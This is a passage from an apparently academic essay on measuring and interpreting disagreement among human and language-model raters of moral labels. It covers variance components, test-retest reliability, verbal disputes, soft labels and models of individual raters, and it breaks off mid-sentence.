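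That figure is too low to use as an estimate of ordinary occasion noise, because people answered again within minutes. A variance split based on these answers would count most passing reactions as part of the stable pattern. Two dilemmas are too few to tell whether a particular participant is severe in general or only about those two conflicts, although researchers could still estimate how much severity varies across the whole group. Chen and colleagues designed the experiment to study social influence, and the control group works well for that purpose.

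### Faces and voices rated twice

Repeat ratings are more useful in studies of first impressions, because people rate many items and can't easily remember every answer. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, showed students 200 photographs of celebrities, half of them unfamiliar. Each student rated all the faces from 1 to 7 on one trait, such as dominance or age, then rated them all again in a new order. The students didn't know beforehand that there would be a second round.

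For the dominance of unfamiliar faces, the average correlation was 0.37 between two raters and 0.62 between a rater's own two sets of ratings. Severity affects neither figure, because adding a point to all of someone's ratings doesn't change a correlation. If raters also spread their ratings about equally widely, the correlation between two raters equals the consistency ICC. A rater's correlation with their own earlier ratings has the same denominator, but its numerator also includes the stable pattern, meaning the rater's lasting reactions to particular faces. The gap of 0.25 is therefore the stable pattern's share of the variance. With severity left out, 37% of the variance came from the faces, 25% from the stable pattern and 38% from occasion noise. With only one round of ratings, pattern noise would have been estimated at 63%, and nobody could have told that about three fifths of it was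 inconsistency within raters. When students rated how masculine or feminine the faces looked, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.87, which leaves 8% for the stable pattern.

Kramer and colleagues report two other estimates of shared taste in dominance, 14% and 45%. The 14% is the square of the 0.37 correlation, but squaring is a mistake here because the correlation is already the shared proportion of the variance. The 45% comes from Hönekopp's beholder index, which excludes occasion noise. Dividing 0.37 by 0.62 should give roughly the same figure as the index, but it gives 60%. Part of the difference may come from raters who stretch or compress the scale, which counts as private taste in the index but does not affect correlations.

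These estimates are rough because only ten students rated each trait. Both rounds also took place in one session, so a reaction that lasted an hour would count as part of the stable pattern. The true stable share for dominance could therefore be below 25%.

Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, used larger groups, with about thirty people for each trait. Their participants also rated everything twice in a single session of only five to ten minutes, and the analysis separated the effects of the item, the rater and their interaction from the remainder. The interaction therefore excludes inconsistency between the two ratings, but it still includes any passing reaction that affected both.

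For traits that people have to infer, such as trustworthiness and competence, the interaction between rater and voice or face often accounted for about as much variance as differences between the voices or faces themselves. For dominance, it sometimes accounted for more. Lavan and Sutherland did not count the rater component as personal taste, because it may only reflect how people use the scale.

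In Lavan and Sutherland's first experiment, the voices all said the same two-word greeting, recorded in a studio. In the second, they spoke naturally for two or three seconds, with different words. The interaction made up a larger share of the variance for all eight traits in the second experiment, while the remainder hardly changed. They suggest that the natural recordings gave listeners more information to form consistent personal impressions from. The speakers, listeners and languages also differed between the experiments, so this is only one explanation. If it is right, short descriptions of moral cases might produce less of a stable pattern than full stories, which give people more details to react to differently.

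### From faces to moral cases

Moral labels may not divide in the same proportions. People judge a face at a glance, but they can give reasons for a moral verdict and use the same reasons again next month. They may also have thought about the issue before. Kramer and colleagues found that raters agreed with themselves more about celebrities' faces they knew, perhaps because they already had an opinion of them. A rater with a firm view on lying might be similarly consistent about lies. But moral cases often involve competing considerations, and the kidney studies found that people waver when these are nearly balanced.

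The 0.62 correlation for dominance is also not directly comparable with the 0.66 that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for sacrificial dilemmas. The dominance correlation is calculated across one person's ratings of many faces, so it is higher when the faces differ a lot. The dilemma correlation is calculated across many people's ratings of one dilemma, so it is higher when people differ in severity.

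A fairer comparison uses only the variance between raters of the same item. For dominance, the stable pattern accounts for 25 of the 63 percentage points left after removing differences between faces, or about 40%. For the dilemmas, the stable share was about two thirds, even though the repeat ratings came a week later rather than a few minutes later. This could mean that moral judgments are steadier than impressions of dominance. But the figure for the dilemmas includes severity, so it could also mean that people differ a lot in how willing they are to sacrifice one person for five.

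Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's published data could help decide between these explanations. Because every participant rated all six dilemmas twice, researchers could directly estimate level noise, the stable pattern and occasion noise for moral judgments. The estimates would apply only to dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. Someone who says one should not do any of the six acts may still be lenient about lying and shoplifting.

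## When is a stable difference a genuine moral disagreement?

Even if those estimates showed a large stable pattern, repetition alone wouldn't show what the raters differ about, as with the federal judges. Anna could rate the bedside lie 6 and Ben could rate it 3 every time, even if they held the same moral views.

Anna may have misread the instructions and be rating how wrong most people would find the lie. She may also be assuming different facts. For example, both of them may think a kind deception is fine as long as the person never finds out, but Anna pictures a mother with weeks to live, who will soon ask why her elder son hasn't come, and Ben pictures one who will die that night. Or they may understand a word differently. *Data annotations as pedagogical hints* (Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues, 2026) describes a class in which students scored photographs of skin for hair as "none",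 "some" or "a lot". Two students could see the same hairs and still disagree every time about whether they were "a lot". Differences in how Anna and Ben habitually use the scale can also persist.

### Merely verbal disputes

Anna and Ben disagree about the bedside lie only if they are judging the same thing. David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what an expression in the sentence means. In one of his examples, Sue says something false that she believes is true. One person says she lied, because he thinks any false statement is a lie, and another says she didn't. They agree about what Sue said, what she believed and how to judge her morally, so they disagree only about what "lie" means.

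To find out whether a dispute is verbal, Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word and seeing whether any of the dispute remains. Suppose Anna says that the younger son lied to his mother and Ben says that he didn't. We can ask them, without using the word "lie", whether he knew his brother was dead, whether he wanted his mother to believe otherwise, and whether he should have told her the truth. If they answer all three questions alike, the dispute was probably verbal. If only Anna thinks he should have told the truth, they have a moral dispute as well. Many disputes are only partly verbal, which Chalmers allows for.

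This method is harder to apply to the most basic moral words. Chalmers imagines a follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their consequences, arguing about which acts are right. If we ban "right", they can argue about what people "ought" to do, but that means nearly the same thing. Once we ban every moral word, they may agree about everything they can still say. By the usual rule, their dispute would count as verbal. Chalmers thinks the dispute is real and that they have no words left to express it. He calls disputes like this "bedrock".

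He relies on intuition and admits that he has no conclusive argument against philosophers who think no moral word is more basic than the others. Researchers can avoid this problem by replacing only the word on the label. "Wrong" might mean "less than ideal" to Anna and "deserving blame" to Ben. If both think that the son should have told the truth but that nobody should blame him, their ratings of 6 and 3 may differ because they use "wrong" differently. If they disagree about whether he should have told the truth, their use of the word can't fully explain the difference.

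Some verbal disputes may not depend on the meaning of any word in the sentence. In *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, Vermeulen (2018) argues that accounts like Chalmers's miss some cases because they focus on what the disputed sentence means. With moral labels, for example, Anna might be judging the act while Ben judges the son, even though they understand every word the same way.

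Verbal differences can matter, too. Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, finds no strict logical relation between whether a dispute is merely verbal and whether it lacks substance. Chalmers notes that much can depend on what a community calls "torture". A dataset meant to record how people use the word "lie" should keep Ben's usage even if he and Anna agree about everything else.

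### Similar cases, values and agreed facts

Researchers can use five tests to help tell whether a lasting difference is moral. They can check whether the difference recurs in cases that share a morally relevant feature and whether separately measured values predict it. They can also check whether it persists when the case is reworded and the raters agree on the facts, whether the rater endorses the judgment on review and gives a reason, and whether other raters share that judgment. None of these tests is conclusive, since a difference that isn't moral can pass any of them and a moral one can fail.

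If Anna objects to deceiving people, she should also judge a faked sick day or a forged reference more harshly than Ben does, but not shoplifting, once we allow for her general severity. Misreading one story wouldn't produce that pattern. The federal judges who differed over fraud and robbery seem to have shown a pattern of this kind. But Anna's pattern could also come from how she understands a word. If she takes "lied" to mean "lied for gain", she will rate every story that contains the word more harshly. Researchers should choose which feature to test, such as deception, before they see the labels, because if they try twenty irrelevant features at the usual 5% threshold, on average one will seem to matter. Anna could also have a real moral view that shows no pattern, if she objects only to deceiving the dying and the dataset has just one such case.

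Measuring people's values separately gives a different kind of evidence. The federal judges' attitudes to the aims of punishment predicted their sentences, and misreading a case description would not explain that. But when values and judgments are both rated, a habit of choosing high numbers can create a correlation by itself. Someone who gives most things a 6 will rate both the importance of honesty and the wrongness of lies at 6. Asking people to rank their values avoids this problem.

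The correlation can also look weak because both measures are noisy. If values completely determined the lasting part of people's ratings of an act, the highest correlation we could expect would be:

highest expected correlation = √(test-retest correlation of the ratings × test-retest correlation of the values score)

If the ratings have a reliability of 0.66, as in the sacrificial dilemmas, and the values score has a reliability of 0.70, the highest correlation we could expect to observe between them is 0.68. An observed correlation of 0.40 would then correspond to a correlation of about 0.59 between the stable parts of the two measures. Even a high correlation across the group wouldn't show that Anna's 6 came from her values.

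Researchers can test for verbal and factual differences more directly by changing the story. They could replace "lied to her" with the son's actual words and add that the mother will die within the hour. If the gap between Anna and Ben shrinks from three points to one, most of it probably came from the wording or the facts. Some raters need to judge the unchanged story again for comparison, because the gap could also shrink through regression to the mean.

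A gap that remains after these changes may still come from a misread instruction or a rater's habits in using the scale, since rewording the story affects neither. Anna may also ignore the added facts and keep picturing a mother who finds out, so it helps to ask raters what they assumed. A gap that disappears may still have been a moral disagreement. Anna may think the son had no right to risk his mother's finding out, while Ben thinks the risk was worth taking, and their ratings would then match if the new story removed the risk.

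### Asking raters to review their own labels

Someone who misread a story may notice the mistake on a careful second look, whereas someone with a moral view should stand by the label and be able to give a reason. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used this kind of review in *VariErr NLI*, the dataset that Chew and colleagues re-analysed, to separate mistakes from legitimate differences. Four annotators labelled the second sentence of each pair true, false or undetermined, given the first, so the task wasn't a moral one. Earlier annotators had already disagreed on all 500 pairs.

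The annotators could choose more than one label and wrote one sentence explaining each choice. At least a month later (Chew and colleagues put the gap at two months), they reviewed all 1,933 explanations without seeing who had written them. They approved 88.6% of their own explanations, and at least two of the three other annotators approved 82.8%.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it approved their own explanation. By that definition, 129 of the 878 labels were errors, counting each label once per item. They also report self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 items, which is more items than 129 errors could cover. The 188 presumably include every item where someone failed to approve one of their own explanations, even if the label didn't count as an error.

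Removing the labels that annotators had given but no longer supported raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Disagreement therefore fell from 65% to 50% of the level expected by chance, so roughly three quarters of it remained. Keeping only the labels that most of the other annotators approved raised alpha to 0.69, but removing unpopular labels tends to raise agreement whatever the reason for the disagreement.

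One pair of sentences shows how hard it is to decide what counts as an error. In the first, a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each. In the second, preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled the second sentence false because the first gives the price as 5 or 6 cents, but later rejected their own explanation. The label therefore counts as an error, although two of the three other annotators approved the explanation. Those two also approved the explanations for "undetermined", so their approval meant only that they found a label defensible.

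In a moral version of this review, Anna would have to say both whether a reason makes sense and whether she would give the same label again. The second question is needed because she can accept that mercy is a reason for the bedside lie and still think the lie was wrong.

Reviewers can also influence one another. In the experiment with Reddit dilemmas, Chen and colleagues showed some participants how many Reddit users had agreed and disagreed with their verdict, without any arguments. Participants then changed their verdict or lost confidence 15.9% of the time, compared with 5.3% in the control group. Where confidence could still rise, it did so in 25.9% of cases, compared with 8.6% in the control group. The annotators in *VariErr NLI* saw everyone's explanations, so they could work out how popular each label had been. Some may have withdrawn a label because they were in the minority, and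 others may have kept one because other annotators had chosen it too.

The reasons people give are imperfect evidence too, because people often misjudge their own thinking, and some can't explain their firm convictions. Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected explanations together with the labels, which reduces the risk that people made up reasons afterwards, but someone can still write a reason that had nothing to do with their choice.

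Chew and colleagues found that annotators' odds of departing from the consensus label were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items, but their odds of rejecting their own explanation on review were about a third lower. The first result is partly circular, because the measure of ambiguity came from the pattern of labels. The second suggests that people who departed from the consensus on ambiguous items usually had a reading they could defend.

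### Lone dissenters and shared mistakes

Lack of support from other raters is some evidence that a label was a slip. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how many approvals their explanations had received from other annotators. The annotators themselves later judged 47 of the 100 least-supported labels to be errors, while a random 100 would contain about 15. But at least one person still stood by each of the other 53, so lack of support is poor evidence against a view that someone continues to defend.

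Even researchers who welcome disagreement sometimes exclude a rater who disagrees with everyone else. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked crowds which medical relation a sentence expressed, such as a drug treating or preventing a disease, and argued that disagreement was informative. But after removing the least clear sentences to avoid penalising anyone unfairly, they marked as low quality any worker who consistently disagreed with the crowd and generally agreed with no other worker. That rule makes sense for sentences about drugs, where a person who agrees with nobody is probably careless, but in a moral task it could remove a sincere dissenter.

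Whether a rater is alone in a view also depends on how many people the researchers ask. Someone whose view is shared by 3% of the population has a 56% chance of being the only person who holds it in a random group of 20 raters, but only a 5% chance in a group of 100. When the group is small, having raters label the same items again can help distinguish dissenters from careless raters, because someone who clicks at random will often contradict their earlier answers and a dissenter with a settled view won't. However, a careless rater who gives every item the same label will also look consistent.

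A whole group of raters can also differ from others for reasons that have nothing to do with values. One of Aroyo and Welty's sentences describes a physician as the first to identify the relationship between haemophilia and haemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease. Medical experts marked the sentence as saying that haemophilia causes the arthropathy, because they knew that it does. The crowd read the sentence more literally and didn't mark it. The experts would probably differ from the crowd on other familiar diseases too, and they could give a reason for it, but they were answering a slightly different question from the crowd.

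Chew and colleagues looked for shared interpretations by examining which annotators approved whose explanations. On their model's hidden scale, the variance was 1.16 for how readily annotators approved explanations, 0.94 for items, and 0.23 for particular pairings of writer and judge. They conclude that the annotators' individual interpretations describe the task better than a single truth does. The evidence for shared interpretations seems weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the largest variance could simply reflect how strict each annotator was. The pairings also include people judging their own explanations, so any tendency to favour one's own work would add to the 0.23. Chew and colleagues also caution that two people may agree because they learned from the same guidelines or use the same shortcut, such as looking for words that appear in both sentences.

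*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) groups raters using only their labels, in 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech covering 18 languages. When raters choose one label per text, the method calculates Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters on the texts both have labelled, and uses 1 minus kappa as the distance between them. A standard clustering program then groups raters who are close together. For example, it divided eleven people who had labelled texts in Nigerian Pidgin into clusters of three, three and five. The majority label for a text within each cluster becomes that cluster's label.

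Belay and colleagues report that models trained on the clusters' labels classified texts better than models trained on majority votes or on each individual's labels. This makes the clusters useful, but it doesn't show that they represent different viewpoints. The researchers set the number of clusters in advance, usually to the smallest number of people who labelled any one text, so the program would produce three clusters even if all eleven raters had answered at random. They also scored the models against the majority's labels, so a higher score means closer agreement with the majority. Kappa depends partly on how often people use each label, so a cluster may contain people who are equally strict but object to different things.

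Researchers could test whether the clusters are real by forming them from half of the items and checking whether members also agree more with one another than with outsiders on the other half. Using labels from a second sitting for that check would also show whether the clusters last. But a lone dissenter would be placed in some cluster, and the majority vote there would still remove the dissenting label.

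### Splitting the stable pattern further

Groups and features can be used to divide the stable pattern itself:

stable pattern = group-by-item + feature-by-rater + unexplained rest

Group-by-item variance arises when groups differ in how they react to particular items, while feature-by-rater variance arises when individual raters differ in how they react to a feature, such as deception, wherever it occurs.

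Suppose Anna and Carla are students, and Ben and David are pensioners. They judge two acts of deception and two of taking something, often enough that occasion noise averages out. After we allow for each rater's severity and each act's average, these lasting reactions remain, in points:

| | Bedside lie | Faked sick day | Shoplifting | Keeping a found wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (student) | +2 | +2 | −1 | −3 |
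| Carla (student) | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Ben (pensioner) | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| David (pensioner) | −2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

The squares of the sixteen numbers add up to 36. The students' average reactions to the four acts are +1, +1, 0 and −2, and the pensioners' are −1, −1, 0 and +2. If we replace each person's reactions with their group's averages, the squares add up to 24, so group-by-item differences account for 67% of the total.

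Next, we subtract the group averages. Anna is then one point harder than the students' average on both deceptions and one point milder on both acts of taking, and Carla is the reverse. These feature-by-rater differences account for 8 of the 36, or 22%. The last 4, or 11%, come from Ben and David. Ben is harder than the pensioners' average on the bedside lie and milder on the faked sick day, and David is the reverse. Neither their group nor the feature "deception" explains these differences.

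The order of the steps matters. If we had started with the feature, feature-by-rater differences would have accounted for 67% and group-by-item differences for 22%. This is because 16 of the 36 belong to both. Students are harder than pensioners on deception in general, so either their group or the feature can explain that part. It is clearer to report it separately, as this mixed model does:

```
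lmer(label ~ group * feature + (1 | item) + (1 | rater)
     + (1 | group:item) + (1 | feature:rater) + (1 | item:rater),
     data = ratings)
```

The first term estimates the average differences between groups and between features, including whether one group judges a particular feature more harshly. The last bracket covers the differences that remain unexplained. With repeated labels, occasion noise goes into the remainder, as before. This model needs far more than four raters.

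Even arbitrary reactions would produce some variance in every part. In this example, an average of 33% would fall in group-by-item, 22% in feature-by-rater and 44% in the rest. The 67% for groups is well above the 33% expected by chance, but the 22% for Anna and Carla equals the chance average, so it is no evidence that they view deception differently.

The three parts also don't correspond neatly to moral and non-moral differences. The students might share a misreading, and Anna might understand "lie" in her own way. Ben may judge the bedside lie more harshly than David does because he thinks the dying have a right to the truth. If the researchers had included several cases about dying people and coded that feature, his reaction could have counted as a feature-by-rater difference instead of part of the unexplained rest. What remains unexplained therefore depends on which groups and features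 the researchers thought of.

### Is a lasting moral difference noise?

Many labelling researchers object to calling such differences "noise". Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from seven leading venues, argue that the usual idea of a "ground truth" rests on a fallacy that dismisses human disagreement as a technical problem. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation", because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. "Variation" suits a sentence with two good readings. But if Anna thinks the son should have told the truth and Ben thinks he shouldn't have, they can't both be right, and "disagreement" is the better word.

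Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call differences between raters "noise" when the raters are supposed to be interchangeable. Their argument is strongest in court, where a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge is on duty. That dependence is unfair even if every judge's view is sincere and reasonable, so the argument doesn't assume that there is one true sentence.

One reply is that a court can remove the lottery only by imposing one philosophy of sentencing on every judge, which doesn't show that judges with other philosophies were mistaken. Aroyo and Welty similarly argue that detailed guidelines increase agreement without improving the labels. In one project, the guidelines told annotators to treat geographical relations as fixed, so they had to label a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere to escape the chaos in the capital as placing her in the capital. A rule that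 every deliberate falsehood is seriously wrong would likewise bring Ben's label closer to Anna's without changing his mind. Kahneman and colleagues could accept all this and still point out that a court has to give each defendant a single sentence.

The case for keeping the differences is that a single label discards information. Aroyo and Welty's workers all agreed when a sentence stated plainly that antibiotics treat typhus, but disagreed when another sentence only hinted at a connection. Majority labels would make the two sentences look equally clear. Similarly, anyone who wants to know what people think should keep the difference between an act that 60% of people condemn and one that 99% condemn.

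Divided labels are evidence about moral opinion only if the division doesn't come from raters wavering or making mistakes. Aroyo and Welty found that the distribution of labels hardly changed once they had 15 to 20 workers per sentence. This doesn't show that each worker had a settled interpretation, because the proportion of heads in a series of coin tosses also stabilizes as the number of tosses grows. Plank acknowledges that separating errors from informative differences is an open challenge. Raumanns and colleagues found that many of their students still wanted clearer guidelines after the class, and took this as a sign that the students hadn't yet learned to see disagreement as a feature. The students may have been right about labeling hair in photographs, since a guideline could define "a lot" of hair without suppressing anyone's perspective.

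Aroyo and Welty also claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative and closely tied to consensus. The case for keeping disagreement doesn't need this claim, which is awkward when applied to moral labels. If consensus determined what was wrong, a lone critic of a cruel custom would be mistaken simply because everyone else approved of it.

Whether the difference between Anna and Ben is noise depends on what the labels are meant to measure. Raumanns and colleagues describe a distinction, which they credit to Röttger and others, between prescriptive labelling, which assumes one correct label, and descriptive labelling, which allows several valid interpretations. For moral labels, it helps to be more specific:

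| What the labels should measure | What a lasting moral difference between Anna and Ben means |
|---|---|
| Whether an act breaks a written rule | It is noise if it affects their labels, because both should apply the rule whatever they think of it |
| What a population thinks about the act | It is part of the result |
| What Anna thinks about the act | Her view is the result, and Ben's is at most a clue to it |
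| Whether the act really is wrong | At least one of them may be mistaken, but the labels don't show which |

If we apply Chalmers's method to this dispute too and drop the word "noise", the two sides have less to argue about. Kahneman wants critics to differ about films, and Plank counts slips of attention as errors, so they could probably agree on every row of the table. They might still disagree about which row describes the moral labels used to train a chatbot. That disagreement would be about more than a word, because it depends on whether the chatbot should give everyone the same moral answer.

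## How should labels be collected and used once the causes are known?

A dataset that records what a population thinks of an act needs a different plan from one that records what Anna thinks of it.

### More raters or more repeats?

Suppose researchers want to know how wrong a population finds the bedside lie on average, and they can pay for six labels. Their average can miss the population's because the raters they happened to recruit are unusually severe, or unusually hard on this sort of lie. It can also miss because some raters answered on an odd day. New raters reduce both kinds of error, but repeats by the same raters reduce only the effect of odd days. For a random sample of raters, and with each name standing for a variance:

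error variance of an item's average label = (level noise + stable pattern) / raters + occasion noise / (raters × repeats)

"Repeats" here is the number of times each rater judges the item. The components from Carla, Anna and Ben's ratings (0.42, 1.83 and 1.00) give these results:

| Six labels from | Calculation | Error variance | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six raters, once each | 2.25/6 + 1/6 | 0.54 | 0.7 |
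| Three raters, twice each | 2.25/3 + 1/6 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| One rater, six times | 2.25/1 + 1/6 | 2.42 | 1.6 |

Occasion noise adds the same amount to the error variance in every row, because every row has six labels. The rest of the variance depends on the number of raters. Even if three raters repeated their judgments forever, the error variance would still be 0.75, which is worse than six raters answering once.

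A new rater's first label can cost more than a repeat label, since someone has to recruit and instruct the rater. With these components, though, asking everyone twice is more cost-effective only if that first label costs more than 5.5 times as much as a repeat.

If the same raters judge every act and only the ranking of the acts matters, level noise does not affect the result, because a severe rater raises all the averages equally. The three error variances are then 0.47, 0.78 and 2.00, so using new raters still reduces error more.

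A pilot in which each rater answers once is enough to choose the number of raters, because the error variance of the average is 3.25 divided by that number. This holds however much of the 3.25 comes from lasting differences between raters. But researchers need repeated answers to tell whether raters disagree with each other or waver in their own answers. To do both, they can collect one label per item from many raters and have those raters repeat a random sample of their items on another day.

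*PainterBench* (2026), a test of how creatively language models draw, uses a one-round pilot in this way. Its rule gives the number of raters needed for their average to have a reliability of 0.75:

raters needed = 3 × (1 − agreement ICC) / agreement ICC, rounded up

The 3 comes from 0.75/(1 − 0.75); for a target of 0.9, it would be 9. In an earlier collection of drawings, a single rater had a reliability of 0.39, so the rule gives five raters. Carla, Anna and Ben's variance components imply an ICC of 0.44, so it gives four. But if a dataset contained only borderline acts, with an item variance of 0.5 instead of 2.56, the same kind of raters would have an ICC of 0.13, and the researchers would need 20 of them.

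### One person's own view

The advice reverses if researchers want to know what Anna thinks. Her severity and her lasting reaction to the lie are now part of the answer, so only occasion noise counts as error:

error variance of Anna's average label = occasion noise / repeats

As an estimate of Anna's view, one label from her has an error variance of 1.00, and the average of six has 0.17. Averaging one label from each of six strangers would estimate her view much less accurately, with an error variance of 2.79. Of this, 0.54 comes from estimating the population's average view, and 2.25 is the variance of individual views around that average. No number of strangers could bring the total below 2.25.

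If Anna has answered only once, other people's labels can still help estimate her lasting view, though a second label from her would be better evidence. With these components, 69% of the variance between raters is stable, so part of any unusual answer is probably temporary. If the population's average is 3 and Anna says 6, the best estimate of her lasting view is about 5.1, assuming the differences follow bell curves. This adjustment lowers the expected error variance from 1.00 to 0.69, but it pulls every unusual answer towards the average, so it would make a firm dissenter look more moderate than she is.

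### Ranking eight models with three raters

*Two Emojis of Difference* provides a worked example of planning, although its task isn't moral. Three raters judged the emojis that eight language models chose for 290 Bangla sentences, making 6,960 judgments in total. Differences between raters and their reactions to particular sentences together made up 52% of the random variance, and the residual made up another 32.6%. Nobody rated the same emojis twice, so the residual may include lasting reactions as well as occasion noise.

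The study was meant to rank the models, so the relevant reliability is that of each model's average rating. With each name again standing for a variance:

reliability = model / (model + model-by-rater / raters + model-by-sentence / sentences + remainder / (raters × sentences))

The paper puts this at 0.336 and calculates that a reliability of 0.8 would take 27 raters. With three raters, no number of sentences would be enough to reach 0.8, because adding sentences doesn't shrink the model-by-rater term. If one rater likes a particular model's style, thousands more sentences will only measure that taste more precisely. For example, one rater gave about a third of a point more for every additional emoji, and another showed no clear preference for longer answers. Leaving out one of the three raters changed the top-ranked model in two of the three cases.

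Even 27 raters may be too few to rank the models reliably. The mean square for the models (11.85) is smaller than the mean square for the interaction between models and raters (20.25), so the usual subtraction gives a negative variance estimate for the models. The real differences between models may therefore be close to zero, but the published reliability appears to treat the whole spread of the eight averages as real differences.

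The same problem would arise if three people compared the moral advice of eight chatbots and each had a lasting preference for a particular chatbot's manner. The paper sensibly recommends running a small crossed pilot before collecting thousands of judgments.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* also found that ignoring who gave which label makes a study look easier than it is. When its simulations tracked each rater's behaviour across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for the DICES safety labels, by one measure, and from 9 to 20 for a dataset of toxicity labels.

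### Majority votes, soft labels and models of raters

Developers can train a classifier on majority votes, on the share of raters who gave each label (a soft label), or on every rater's own labels. Each choice treats the components differently:

| Form of the labels | Level noise and stable pattern | Occasion noise |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Mostly cancel out with many raters, along with minority views; with few raters, look like differences between items | The same |
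| Soft label | Remain as a division of opinion, but without showing who holds which view | Looks like a division of opinion |
| Each rater's own labels | Remain, including quirks | Mostly cancels out if the rater gave many labels; otherwise looks like a personal view |

A majority vote among only a few raters isn't a reliable guide to what most people think. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that two sentences containing the same phrase can get opposite labels because different people judged them. Suppose 60% of the population would condemn each of two acts, and a separate panel of three judges each act. The two majority votes will differ 46% of the time. A classifier trained on those labels would then be trained to distinguish the acts, although only the panels differed.

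Majority votes are more suitable when the label should show whether an act breaks a written rule. They can also serve as a rough summary. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares ethical judgments by people and language models, uses the majority vote of three raters from a pool of five as a practical point of comparison, and explicitly not as moral ground truth.

A soft label records how annotators split, such as 60/40. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when a question is truly uncertain, the distribution of labels is the correct training target. That is right for a classifier meant to predict what a randomly chosen person will answer, because that answer will contain occasion noise too, but wrong for one meant to learn how many people hold each view. If everyone considers an act wrong but gives the opposite answer a fifth of the time by mistake, the soft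 label will be 80% "wrong" and suggest a dissenting minority that doesn't exist. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) similarly objects that earlier work on such labels tends to overlook the mix of noise and signal in the variation.

Soft labels seem to work well in practice. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large 2025 study in which two simple methods, training on soft labels and training on each label as a separate example, beat more complex ones. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), a classifier's predictions were closer to the raters' distribution with soft labels (a distance of 0.356) than with label smoothing (0.473), which adds the same amount of doubt to every item. But both comparisons score predictions against the distribution of raters' labels, so a classifier can also improve its score by predicting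 where raters waver.

The shares are also imprecise. If 60% of the population condemns an act, the share among five raters has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Adding raters reduces this error but doesn't remove occasion noise. Researchers with repeated labels can try to correct for that noise, as Gordon and colleagues do with their deconvolution, or publish a self-contradiction rate beside each share.

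Current models of individual raters go back largely to Davani and colleagues, who built on a few earlier attempts. They used the language model BERT to turn each text into a list of numbers, and trained a separate final layer for each rater to predict that rater's verdict from them. In one of their datasets, 18 raters had labelled 27,665 social media posts as hate speech or not, with at least three raters per post.

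The 18 layers voted on each post to predict its majority label, and achieved an F1 score of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a classifier trained on majority labels. F1 combines the share of hateful posts that a classifier catches with the share of the posts it flags that are hateful, and its maximum is 100. Training a completely separate classifier for each rater gave only 53.5, presumably because many raters had labeled too few posts.

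The results for six emotions in Reddit posts were less clear. With all 82 raters, the approach beat majority labels on two emotions. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels each, it beat them on four, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped. A moral dataset in which each person judges twenty acts would be far too small for this approach.

Given enough labels, such a model can learn that Anna is severe, or that she judges every lie harshly. Her passing reactions will mostly cancel out because they have little to do with the text. But the model will learn her quirks along with her moral views. If she misread the instructions, her layer will reproduce the misreading, and if she did all her labelling on one bad day, it will reproduce her mood. Davani and colleagues suggest adjusting one model to different value systems by using different raters'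 layers. Developers should first test whether the differences between those raters are moral.

It's also hard to say how good the predictions are without repeated labels. The layers predicted individual labels with an F1 score of 63.2, but nobody knows how closely the raters' labels would have matched their own from a month earlier. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, even a perfect model of their lasting views will be right only 86% of the time. This fits Keswani and colleagues' finding that people with unstable answers were harder to predict.

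Some later methods, including those of Ivey and colleagues and Belay and colleagues, model groups of raters rather than individuals, which gives them more labels to learn from but loses individual views.

### Language models as raters

A language model's occasion noise appears as variation between fresh runs. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* had GPT-4o compare two business plans 100 times with the same prompt. A language model calculates a probability for each possible answer and then draws one at random, so its answers can vary even when the probabilities stay the same. GPT-4o's probabilities also shifted between runs, and its probability of choosing the first plan ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. The paper reports that these shifts persisted at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, and attributes them to hardware and rounding.

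The wording of the prompt is a separate source of variation. The model's preference between two business plans differed by up to 28 percentage points across five phrasings of the same question, although using synonyms changed it by only about 3 points. Having the model answer as an environmental activist instead of the company's founder changed it by 85 points, but that shift shouldn't count as noise because the new role changes what the model is asked to judge. All these results come from older models judging a single pair of plans, so they show that the effects can be large but not how large they usually are.

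In Messing's safety study, the choice of model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall share of responses judged safe, and differences between models on particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Variation between repeated runs accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three models and three wordings instead of one of each would lower the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many model calls. Adding two more wordings and running each combination eight times would lower it by only another 5% and require 120 times as many calls as the original design.

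Repeated runs matter more for labels on single items than for averages over many items. Messing explains that run-to-run variation is large for individual items and becomes negligible only when averaged over all of them. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends three to five wordings, 20 runs and two models for each label. That many runs may be sensible for finding out how one model tends to label one item, but for an average over many items, the money would probably be better spent on more models.

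A hundred runs of one model are still one rater. In the planning formula they count as repeats, so they reduce occasion noise but leave the model's severity and lasting reactions unchanged. Different models aren't equivalent to different people either, because they make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

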